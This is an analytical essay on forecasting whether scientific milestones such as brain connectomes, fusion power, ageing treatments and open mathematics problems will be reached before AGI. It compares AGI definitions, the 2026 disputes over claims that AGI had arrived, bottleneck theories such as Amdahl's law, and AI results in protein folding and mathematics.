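# Which scientific and technological milestones may not be reached before artificial general intelligence, and how to judge such predictions

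## What the question asks, and what counts as AGI and as a finished milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about all the intellectual work a skilled human can. Scientists and engineers in other fields have large unfinished goals, such as mapping every connection in the human brain, building machines that assemble products atom by atom, curing ageing, and building power stations that run on nuclear fusion. An order-of-arrival forecast is the probability that one of these goals, or milestones, is reached before AGI, regardless of when either happens. Such forecasts matter to funders of thirty-year projects, who may be paying for work that an AI could soon do for much less. They also matter to people who plan for AGI and need some idea of what the world will be like when it arrives.

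In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made an early attempt to picture the world before advanced AGI. He wrote that people tend to imagine advanced AGI appearing in a world much like the present one, though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. So he brainstormed changes that seemed plausible and would matter to AI safety or policy, including nanofactories, cheap fusion energy, very fine brain scanning, pandemics and new ideologies. He and a colleague, Asya Bergal, added a button that generates a random future from the probabilities a reader gives for each change happening before advanced AGI. Kokotajlo also supplied preset probabilities, but he warned that he had spent only a few seconds on each, that the criteria were ambiguous, and that nobody should take the numbers seriously.

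The reasoning around the list has held up better than the numbers. Kokotajlo warned that the button treats the entries as independent when they are not, and one of his own entries, better research tools, could bring about several of the others. He also noticed that a general slowdown in science would delay AI along with other technologies. Their dates can therefore move a long way without changing their order. Wars and disasters, however, would be more likely to come before AGI if it were delayed.

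### Two senses of "beat", and three reasons for coming late

"AI will beat us to it" can mean that AGI arrives while the goal is still unfinished, or that AI finishes the goal. An order-of-arrival forecast concerns only the first meaning. People might complete the milestone decades after AGI arrives, with little help from machines, and AGI would still have come first. Conversely, a specialised AI system might finish a milestone years before anyone builds AGI, and the milestone would have come first even though AI did the work. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are nearly sure that AGI will come before mind uploading, but they don't expect uploading to follow soon. They give a 0.5% chance that it happens before AGI and a 4.5% chance that it has happened by five years after AGI.

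A milestone may come after AGI simply because it is slow to reach. Some work contains serial time, which is waiting that no extra staff or thought can shorten. For example, a biologist testing whether a drug lengthens a mouse's life has to wait for the mouse to die. The useful quantity here is the milestone's date without AGI, which is when people would reach it if AGI never came.

A project that is progressing quickly can also finish after AGI if AGI arrives soon. For example, an engineering programme on schedule to finish in 2035 would still be five years too late if AGI arrived in 2030.

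Other milestones may need AGI, because the science is too hard or too laborious for people working with lesser tools. Without AGI, these milestones would take so long that they have almost no chance of coming first, even if AGI takes until 2080. The different reasons a milestone might not come before AGI call for different evidence. A striking new AI model is a reason to think AGI is nearer, but it does not shorten an experiment that has to run for a mouse's lifetime. If a milestone needs AGI, learning that AGI is further off than people thought does not improve the milestone's chances of coming first.

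Kokotajlo counts a human whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular person's brain works, as a form of AGI. By that definition, the first successful emulation would itself be AGI, so it could hardly come before AGI. The 0.5% for mind uploading may therefore partly reflect the definition rather than a judgement about neuroscience.

### When a milestone counts as finished

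"Scientists map the brain" could describe a connectome of a cubic millimetre of tissue, a whole mouse brain or a whole human brain. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) between them. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium more or less reached the smallest of these milestones by publishing a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger, and a human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. A forecaster could reasonably say that the smallest map is done, that the mouse brain may or may not be mapped before AGI, and that the human brain probably won't be.

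Whether a map counts as finished depends on more than its size. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. A map could count as finished after either step. In the cubic millimetre from 2025, proofreaders had corrected only a fraction of the cells. A complete map is also not the same as a working model. Kokotajlo noted that, as of April 2020, researchers had mapped all the connections between the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still could not simulate its behaviour accurately.

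The stage of completion also matters. A first demonstration is one laboratory's announcement that something works, independent confirmation comes when others have checked it, and general availability comes when ordinary customers or patients can get it. A drug against ageing could take many years to get from its first good trial to local clinics. Comparing the first demonstration of AGI with the general availability of the milestone is unfair, and easy to do without noticing. A fair question uses the same stage for both, or at least states which stage it uses for each.

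### Working definitions of AGI

Forecasters who want a question they can score have to replace the word "AGI" with tests, and the tests differ enormously in difficulty.

Near the bottom is a question that Metaculus first published as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that early wording a single unified system had to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

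- pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough that judges take it for a human) at the level of the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
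- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Metaculus has since retitled the question, replacing "AGI" with "weakly general" AI. A confident, credible statement from the developers is enough to settle the question, but if anyone objects, the question's author and two experts vote.

The site has a harder question about the "first general AI system". Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of that question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists a two-hour adversarial Turing test among the criteria. The judges can send text, images and audio, and are instructed to probe.

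The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

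*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychology instead. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and bases its list of ten abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57% (some write-ups give 58%). GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 out of 10 in visual processing, and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

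The authors warn against trusting the total score, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, which would make it "amnesic." The equal weights are also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, separates the theory, which psychologists developed without aiming to judge AI, from the weights and the pass mark, which someone had to choose for machines.

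Two features of these definitions matter most for the order of arrival: the human standard they set and their exclusion of physical work. A system that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities may not be a good neuroscientist, whereas the panel's AGI would outperform 90% of neuroscientists at the non-physical parts of their job. The panel's AGI is therefore far more likely to finish a milestone soon after it arrives, but the higher standard also means it will probably arrive later. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, and the panel's definition covers only non-physical tasks. AGI could therefore arrive under either definition while robots are still clumsy at the physical work a milestone may require, such as slicing brain tissue or looking after mice.

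Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* turns one of these definitions into a question about order of arrival. AGI counts as arriving on the day outside customers can use a system that eventually scores above 95%, as judged by the paper's authors or by a third party using comparable methods. The threshold is a good choice because a system that loses fewer than 5 points must earn more than half marks in every ability, which rules out the amnesic machine. The listed events that might happen before AGI include an announcement by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI, which is consistent because the announcement would use the sense of AGI relevant to its contract with Microsoft.

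### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

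OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials to have met this definition. The same article reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Without human scores for comparison, these results don't show much about whether Astra meets the definition, but they don't look like the scores of a system that has taken over most valuable work.

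The most quoted number comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that the AI has never seen and must work out without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which discards that reasoning so that models from different companies face equal conditions. The higher score may well be the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since a real user has no reason to discard its reasoning after every move. Even so, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not accept a perfect score as proof of AGI because the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

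Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He judges Astra against ten tasks and finds that it can do one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The tasks come from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. The consultancy Forrester considers Marcus's test unfair. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it argues that AGI is already here by criteria it wrote down in August 2025, and that several of Marcus's tasks describe superintelligence.

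Forrester is partly right. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he and Brundage took their tasks partly from criteria for matching leading humans, which is a higher standard. However, the tasks predate Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude it.

The claims have grown since. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The announced proof is a first demonstration and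 needs checking like any other. Even if it holds up, LeCun's objection would still stand, and it is more relevant than the proof to milestones that involve tissue, metal or patients.

If Brockman is right, AGI arrived before every milestone that was still unfinished in September 2026, and the only thing left to forecast is how soon AI will finish them. If Marcus is right, AGI has not arrived, and those milestones could still be reached first. Learning more about brain maps or fusion reactors would not settle who is right, so a forecast that leaves "AGI" undefined cannot be definitively judged right or wrong, even in hindsight.

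### When forecasters expect AGI

The published dates depend just as heavily on the definition.

| Event | Source and date | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |
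| Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

The Metaculus figures change quickly. On 26 July the same two medians were 23 August 2028 and October 2032. Within three months, during which Astra appeared, one moved earlier by about a year and the other by about two. By 26 October the lower end of the "weakly general" range had already passed, so forecasters put about a quarter of their probability on a system that was already public.

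The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the date. The median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Including the other 20% moves the date with even odds to about 2057, based on a rough interpolation between the published quartiles. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 under the same condition.

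There is some reason to think the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. It answered before Astra came out. It also had to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is one narrow measure, and the panel could underestimate progress in software but still be right about other desk jobs.

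The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, gives some of the earliest dates in the debate, but they are for an automated coder, an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. Such a system might greatly speed up the arrival of AGI, but it would not meet the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every desk occupation, so its date should not go in the table as a date for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and judged none of them especially reliable.

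These dates, which run from 2027 to 2050, are for different events, so they don't form a single range with the truth presumably somewhere in the middle. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people would finish the connectome of a whole mouse brain in 2040 if AGI never came. The connectome would then come after AGI on the Metaculus medians, but ten years before it on the panel's median.

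## Theory: what more intelligence can and cannot speed up

If people finished a mouse connectome without AGI, AI would still have helped a good deal, because software well short of AGI already traces the neurons. How much sooner such tools can help people reach a milestone depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting, growing, cutting or building. This balance also determines how long a milestone would take once AGI existed, which is the case most theorists have written about.

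### Amodei's list of limits

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? His essay concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It runs as millions of copies, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. Some definitions of AGI require much less, so a system could pass Metaculus's "weakly general" test long before reaching the level at which Amodei's timeline begins.

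He thinks five things would hold back even powerful AI:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer scientist, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
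- People impose constraints, such as legal requirements on clinical trials, and they can be slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws rule some things out, such as travel faster than light.

Most of these limits weaken with time. More intelligence might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. Amodei expects powerful AI to run into the limits at first and later find ways around many of them, except for physical laws. A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei still gives the limits too much weight, since nobody can be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it. The objection is fair, but a forecaster can't assume that a way around exists, or that anyone would find it in time.

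Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks more talent could raise their rate tenfold or more. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. The projects were often small, and most did not depend on one another, so people could have pursued them at the same time.

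This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Researchers who succeed once get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but nobody keeps a list of the neglected ideas that weren't worth pursuing. An AI that was good at spotting overlooked connections would also spot many that led nowhere, and only experiments could show which were useful.

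Even Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and hardware need some minimum number of rounds. He also thinks that mind uploading probably lies outside his 5-to-10-year window, even with powerful AI. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies may be biased, since optimistic forecasts help them raise money. Amodei's doubts about uploading go against that interest, so they probably deserve more weight than his optimism about cures.

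### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a formula for how much a faster component speeds up a whole job. If a fraction *p* of the job's time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The remaining fraction, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. Suppose thinking takes up 40% of a 20-year research programme, and AI makes it 100 times faster. The eight years of thinking shrink to about a month, but the other 12 years don't change, so the programme as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.66. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that to 1.67.

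Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. Thinking three times faster cuts the programme to 14.7 years, and thinking ten times faster cuts it to 12.8. So a project of this kind could get nearly all the benefit of faster thinking without waiting for AGI. If it started at the beginning of 2026 with thinking ten times faster throughout, it would finish in late 2038, which is later than the Metaculus median dates for AGI but earlier than the expert panel's.

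In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies similar arithmetic to whole fields. In pure mathematics, experiments need few resources, and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. Thinking is perhaps 90% of the bottleneck, so faster thinking could speed up the field about tenfold.

Amodei claims the same tenfold speed-up for biology. If only the thinking got faster, it would have to account for at least 90% of the time biological research now takes, the same share that Duraisamy estimates for mathematics. That is hard to believe, because biologists also have to wait for cultures to incubate and animals to grow.

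Amodei would answer that much else would change too. He is also talking about a whole field, whereas Amdahl's law applies to a single job. Ten times as many research groups could make ten times as many discoveries in a decade, even if no group worked faster. But a forecast of whether a milestone will arrive before AGI concerns one particular discovery. Even if biology made a century of progress in a decade, a milestone that depended on a long chain of experiments could lag far behind the rest of the field.

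### Ways around the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a capable AI could change it. Duraisamy also cautions that the shares of time spent thinking and waiting might shift once AI crosses some threshold.

One option is to redesign the programme so that it has fewer slow steps. This works only if a shorter route exists, the AI knows enough to find it, and the people in charge accept it. Amodei's example is the clinical trial. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks roughly two months would have been enough. However, such a quick trial is possible only once someone has a drug that works very well.

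Laboratories can also run experiments side by side if they have enough equipment and staff and the experiments don't depend on one another's results. Suppose the twelve slow years in the example consist of six two-year experiments in a row. A laboratory that tried ten designs in each round might learn enough to finish in three rounds. That would save six years but take thirty experiments instead of six. However many designs it tried at once, the laboratory would still need at least two years, the length of one experiment.

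Simulation could remove some of the waiting, but only with a model that people have already checked against reality for the quantity and conditions they care about. Engineers have such models for bridges and aircraft wings, but nobody has one for a whole ageing animal. Building one would take years of the same slow data collection it was meant to replace. Without such a model, an AI could still save some time by choosing its experiments better, using the results of each round to narrow down the next.

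### When the scarcest step sets the pace

Growth economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. They treat production, including the production of ideas, as a set of tasks that somebody or something has to do. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI. Bottlenecks could hold growth down in their model, but growth could also explode if AI took over every task in making both goods and ideas, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In its simplest form, the newer paper writes total output as

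*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i* and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If all the tasks but one had infinite output, *Y* would equal the output of the one that was left. Setting σ to one half and giving the fast and slow tasks weights of *p* and 1 − *p* turns the formula into Amdahl's law.

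In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks weak links. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Agrawal and colleagues cite his estimate that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%, the same result Amdahl's law gives when *p* is one third.

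Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes in their model become infinite, but not until around 2060. They label these numbers preliminary. That caution is justified because they took what they call a "heroic" step and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated in the past.

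*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, is a reply from the optimists' side. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly from expecting automation to come sooner than they assume.

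These growth rates are of little use for predicting a particular milestone. GDP depends on weak links across the whole economy, from surgery to plumbing, but a brain-mapping project is limited only by its own weak links, and a rich enough funder can spend heavily on one of them.

The predicted gain also depends on the formula. Agrawal and colleagues divide science into four stages (finding a question, having an idea, producing a design and testing it) and multiply their productivities. A tenfold improvement in design then makes science ten times as productive, even if testing never improves. In the weak-link formula, slow testing would limit the gain. Multiplying makes sense where one stage improves the material for the next, as when better drug designs mean that fewer tests fail. It makes less sense where a stage simply takes time, such as slicing a brain, which better questions don't speed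 up.

### A century in a decade, or normal technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend a claim like Amodei's from biology to technology in general. They argue that AI that can accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known opposing case, *AI as Normal Technology*, the same year. They disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse on several separate points, and a reader can agree with each pair on some of them.

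They differ first on whether AI can replace researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their summary of the paper, say that a century of progress in a decade is likely even if AI never improves itself, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. Their claim applies only "once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", and much of the other side's doubt is about whether that will happen. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the argument, stresses the gap between a model that does well in tests and a product that people can rely on. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives reasons to expect that gap to close slowly. Much of what an organisation knows is a trade secret or was never written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Laboratories surely have much unwritten knowledge too, such as how to keep a particular tissue from tearing.

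Even if AI could replace researchers, more research might not mean proportionally more progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge what they call the common-sense view that science will speed up greatly as AI enters every part of the work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman disputes Amodei's prediction by pointing to the productivity paradox of the 1970s and 1980s, when firms bought many computers but national productivity figures hardly moved for years. But the figures improved in the late 1990s, so the precedent is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent limit.

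The pace of the physical world also limits how fast a system can learn. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars, whose developers have to wait for failures on real roads before the cars can learn from them. The public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. A robot that handled brain tissue would probably learn in a similar way, but it could learn faster than a car because its mistakes would cost less and hurt nobody.

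The last disagreement is over self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make any calculation of what AI cannot do "moot". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits lie outside the AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of their paper, they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. They are right about processes that take a fixed amount of time. A more intelligent AI might find a substitute for observing a mouse over its lifetime, but it can't make the mouse age normally in a week. Their case is weaker where the limit is a shortage of machines, because an AI that could design and run factories could make more.

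The replies from 2026 are mostly about adoption. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. The journalist Derek Thompson praises the normal-technology view, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He worries most about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that they expect slow economic effects because people need time to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They added that an attacker can do harm without doing any of this.

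A single laboratory can also skip most of the adoption process. One well-funded team can finish the first map of a mouse brain if it makes one set of methods work, whatever the rest of the economy does. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about adoption therefore matter a great deal for a milestone such as an ageing drug in ordinary clinics, but much less for a first demonstration.

### Four kinds of limit

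Amodei's factors describe where a difficulty comes from. For forecasting it helps more to sort difficulties by what would remove them.

| Limit | What holds the milestone back | What would bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Nobody has worked out what to do, or the desk work takes years | More or better reasoning, by people or AI |
| Throughput | Machines and people can do only so much physical work in a year | Money, machines, staff and cheaper methods |
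| Serial time | Something has to grow, age or wear out, or one step has to wait for another | A route that avoids the wait |
| Feasibility | The thing may be impossible, or no known route leads to it | A discovery, if there is one to make |

Some of Amodei's factors fit more than one of these categories. The slowness of the outside world is serial time when a biologist is waiting for an animal to age, but a throughput limit when a second microscope would halve the time a job takes. Missing data is usually a throughput limit, because a larger instrument would collect more. Complexity is a thinking limit if better analysis could resolve it and a feasibility limit if nothing could. Human constraints mostly add serial time, and physical laws limit feasibility.

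If thinking is the obstacle to a milestone, progress in AI brings both the milestone and AGI forward. The two are then likely to arrive close together, and the milestone could easily come first if AI becomes good at that field early. If the obstacle is serial time, AI progress hardly changes the milestone's date, so which comes first depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives. Serial time is an obstacle for Amodei's forecast of a doubled human lifespan because, as he admits, nobody could confirm the doubling within his 5 to 10 years.

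Throughput depends on budgets, which depend partly on what funders believe. A funder who expects AGI in five years may decide not to buy the microscopes. If it is unclear whether a milestone is feasible, it may never be reached, and an estimate based only on how long the known steps take would give too early a date.

Most projects have several limits, and removing one leaves the others in place. Even if software traced neurons perfectly, brain mappers would still have to slice and photograph the brain. An impressive AI result therefore brings a milestone forward only if it removes the limit holding the project back at the time.

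### Does any milestone need AGI?

Proving that a milestone needs AGI, and so cannot come before it, would require showing that any system able to reach the milestone could also do nearly all other intellectual work. Whole brain emulation comes close to meeting this requirement, since a working emulation would itself be a form of AGI. It is hard to see how anyone could prove the same for a brain map or a fusion reactor.

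People often argue that a milestone must wait for artificial general intelligence because the work is too hard or too laborious for humans with ordinary tools. That shows a need for better tools or cheaper labour, and a narrow program may supply either. Even without a proof, one could make the claim plausible by listing the thinking that remains and showing that specialised software has stopped improving at it and that people could not do it themselves in any reasonable time.

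Earlier claims of this kind have a poor record. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

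Years before any company head claimed to have AGI, language models were translating sentences that had seemed to require general intelligence. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not translate well without a person's general knowledge of the world. His example was "The box was in the pen", where "pen" must mean a playpen because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Researchers later called such problems AI-complete, meaning that solving one would be as hard as building a machine with general intelligence.

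Both predictions assumed that a machine would have to do the task the way people do it. But Bar-Hillel was less wrong than the chess theorists, because the models that finally translated well did pick up a good deal of general knowledge.

Chess and translation also had quick results or plentiful data, which most of the unfinished milestones lack. A chess game gives a result within minutes, and people had already written billions of sentences for a translation program to learn from. Someone testing a treatment for human ageing may wait decades for a result. So these failures are a good reason to doubt that tracing neurons needs AGI, since proofreaders can mark thousands of examples for software to learn from, and a weaker reason to doubt that treating ageing does. But if the obstacle is slow data, AGI would have to wait for the data too.

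The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. An AI could be better than any living neuroscientist and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it was mediocre at tax law. Mapping a brain might require an AI that good at neuroscience, but it doesn't require skill at tax law. However, companies tend to train one model to do both, so there might be little time to finish the map before AGI arrives.

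## Observation: what AI has already finished or sped up in science

In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that only predicted the shapes of proteins, solved most of a problem that biologists had worked on for about fifty years. It is the clearest case so far of a specialised system reaching a scientific milestone before AGI. The more recent successes come mostly from general-purpose language models and are concentrated in a few fields, above all mathematics.

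### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind set out to calculate the shape from the order alone.

A contest called CASP has tested such calculations every two years since 1994. The organisers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers. Judges lay each predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of those four percentages, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable in accuracy to an experiment. At CASP14, in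 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins, which resembled no known structure, it was 87.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes training the program on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by 2020. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together probably lie close together.

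The archive's managers use a rough figure of $100,000 per structure, which means repeating all those experiments would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold relied on this slow physical work, which experimenters had already spent half a century doing and had made publicly available.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not the steps by which the protein reaches it. Many proteins switch between shapes or have stretches with no fixed shape, and the 2020 version handled both badly. It also helped little in predicting the effect of a single mutation or how a drug molecule binds, though later versions addressed binding. A forecast question about a median CASP score above 90 would have closed in 2020, while one about "solving protein folding" could reasonably still be open.

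### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and computers can now check proofs written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Researchers can therefore test AI on problems whose answers nobody knows.

The most careful test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the public list of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. An AI gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and passes only by submitting a complete proof or disproof in Lean. It has no internet connection but can search an offline library of 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs tested, solved two of the 68 problems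 (3%).

Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, but it leaves these out of the scores. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that AI systems and people had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Astra's 3% fairly measured what one model could do for $300, but it was a poor predictor of how many problems would be solved two months later.

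On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. If each family answers one of the problems, that makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. Even if some of the solutions turn out to be wrong, a 6% success rate on open problems is a large gain for mathematics as a whole. But at that rate any particular problem is still very likely to remain unsolved, which is what matters when forecasting whether that problem will be solved before AGI.

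OpenAI says that each success took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long as the successes, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per successful result, which is still well below a mathematician's annual salary.

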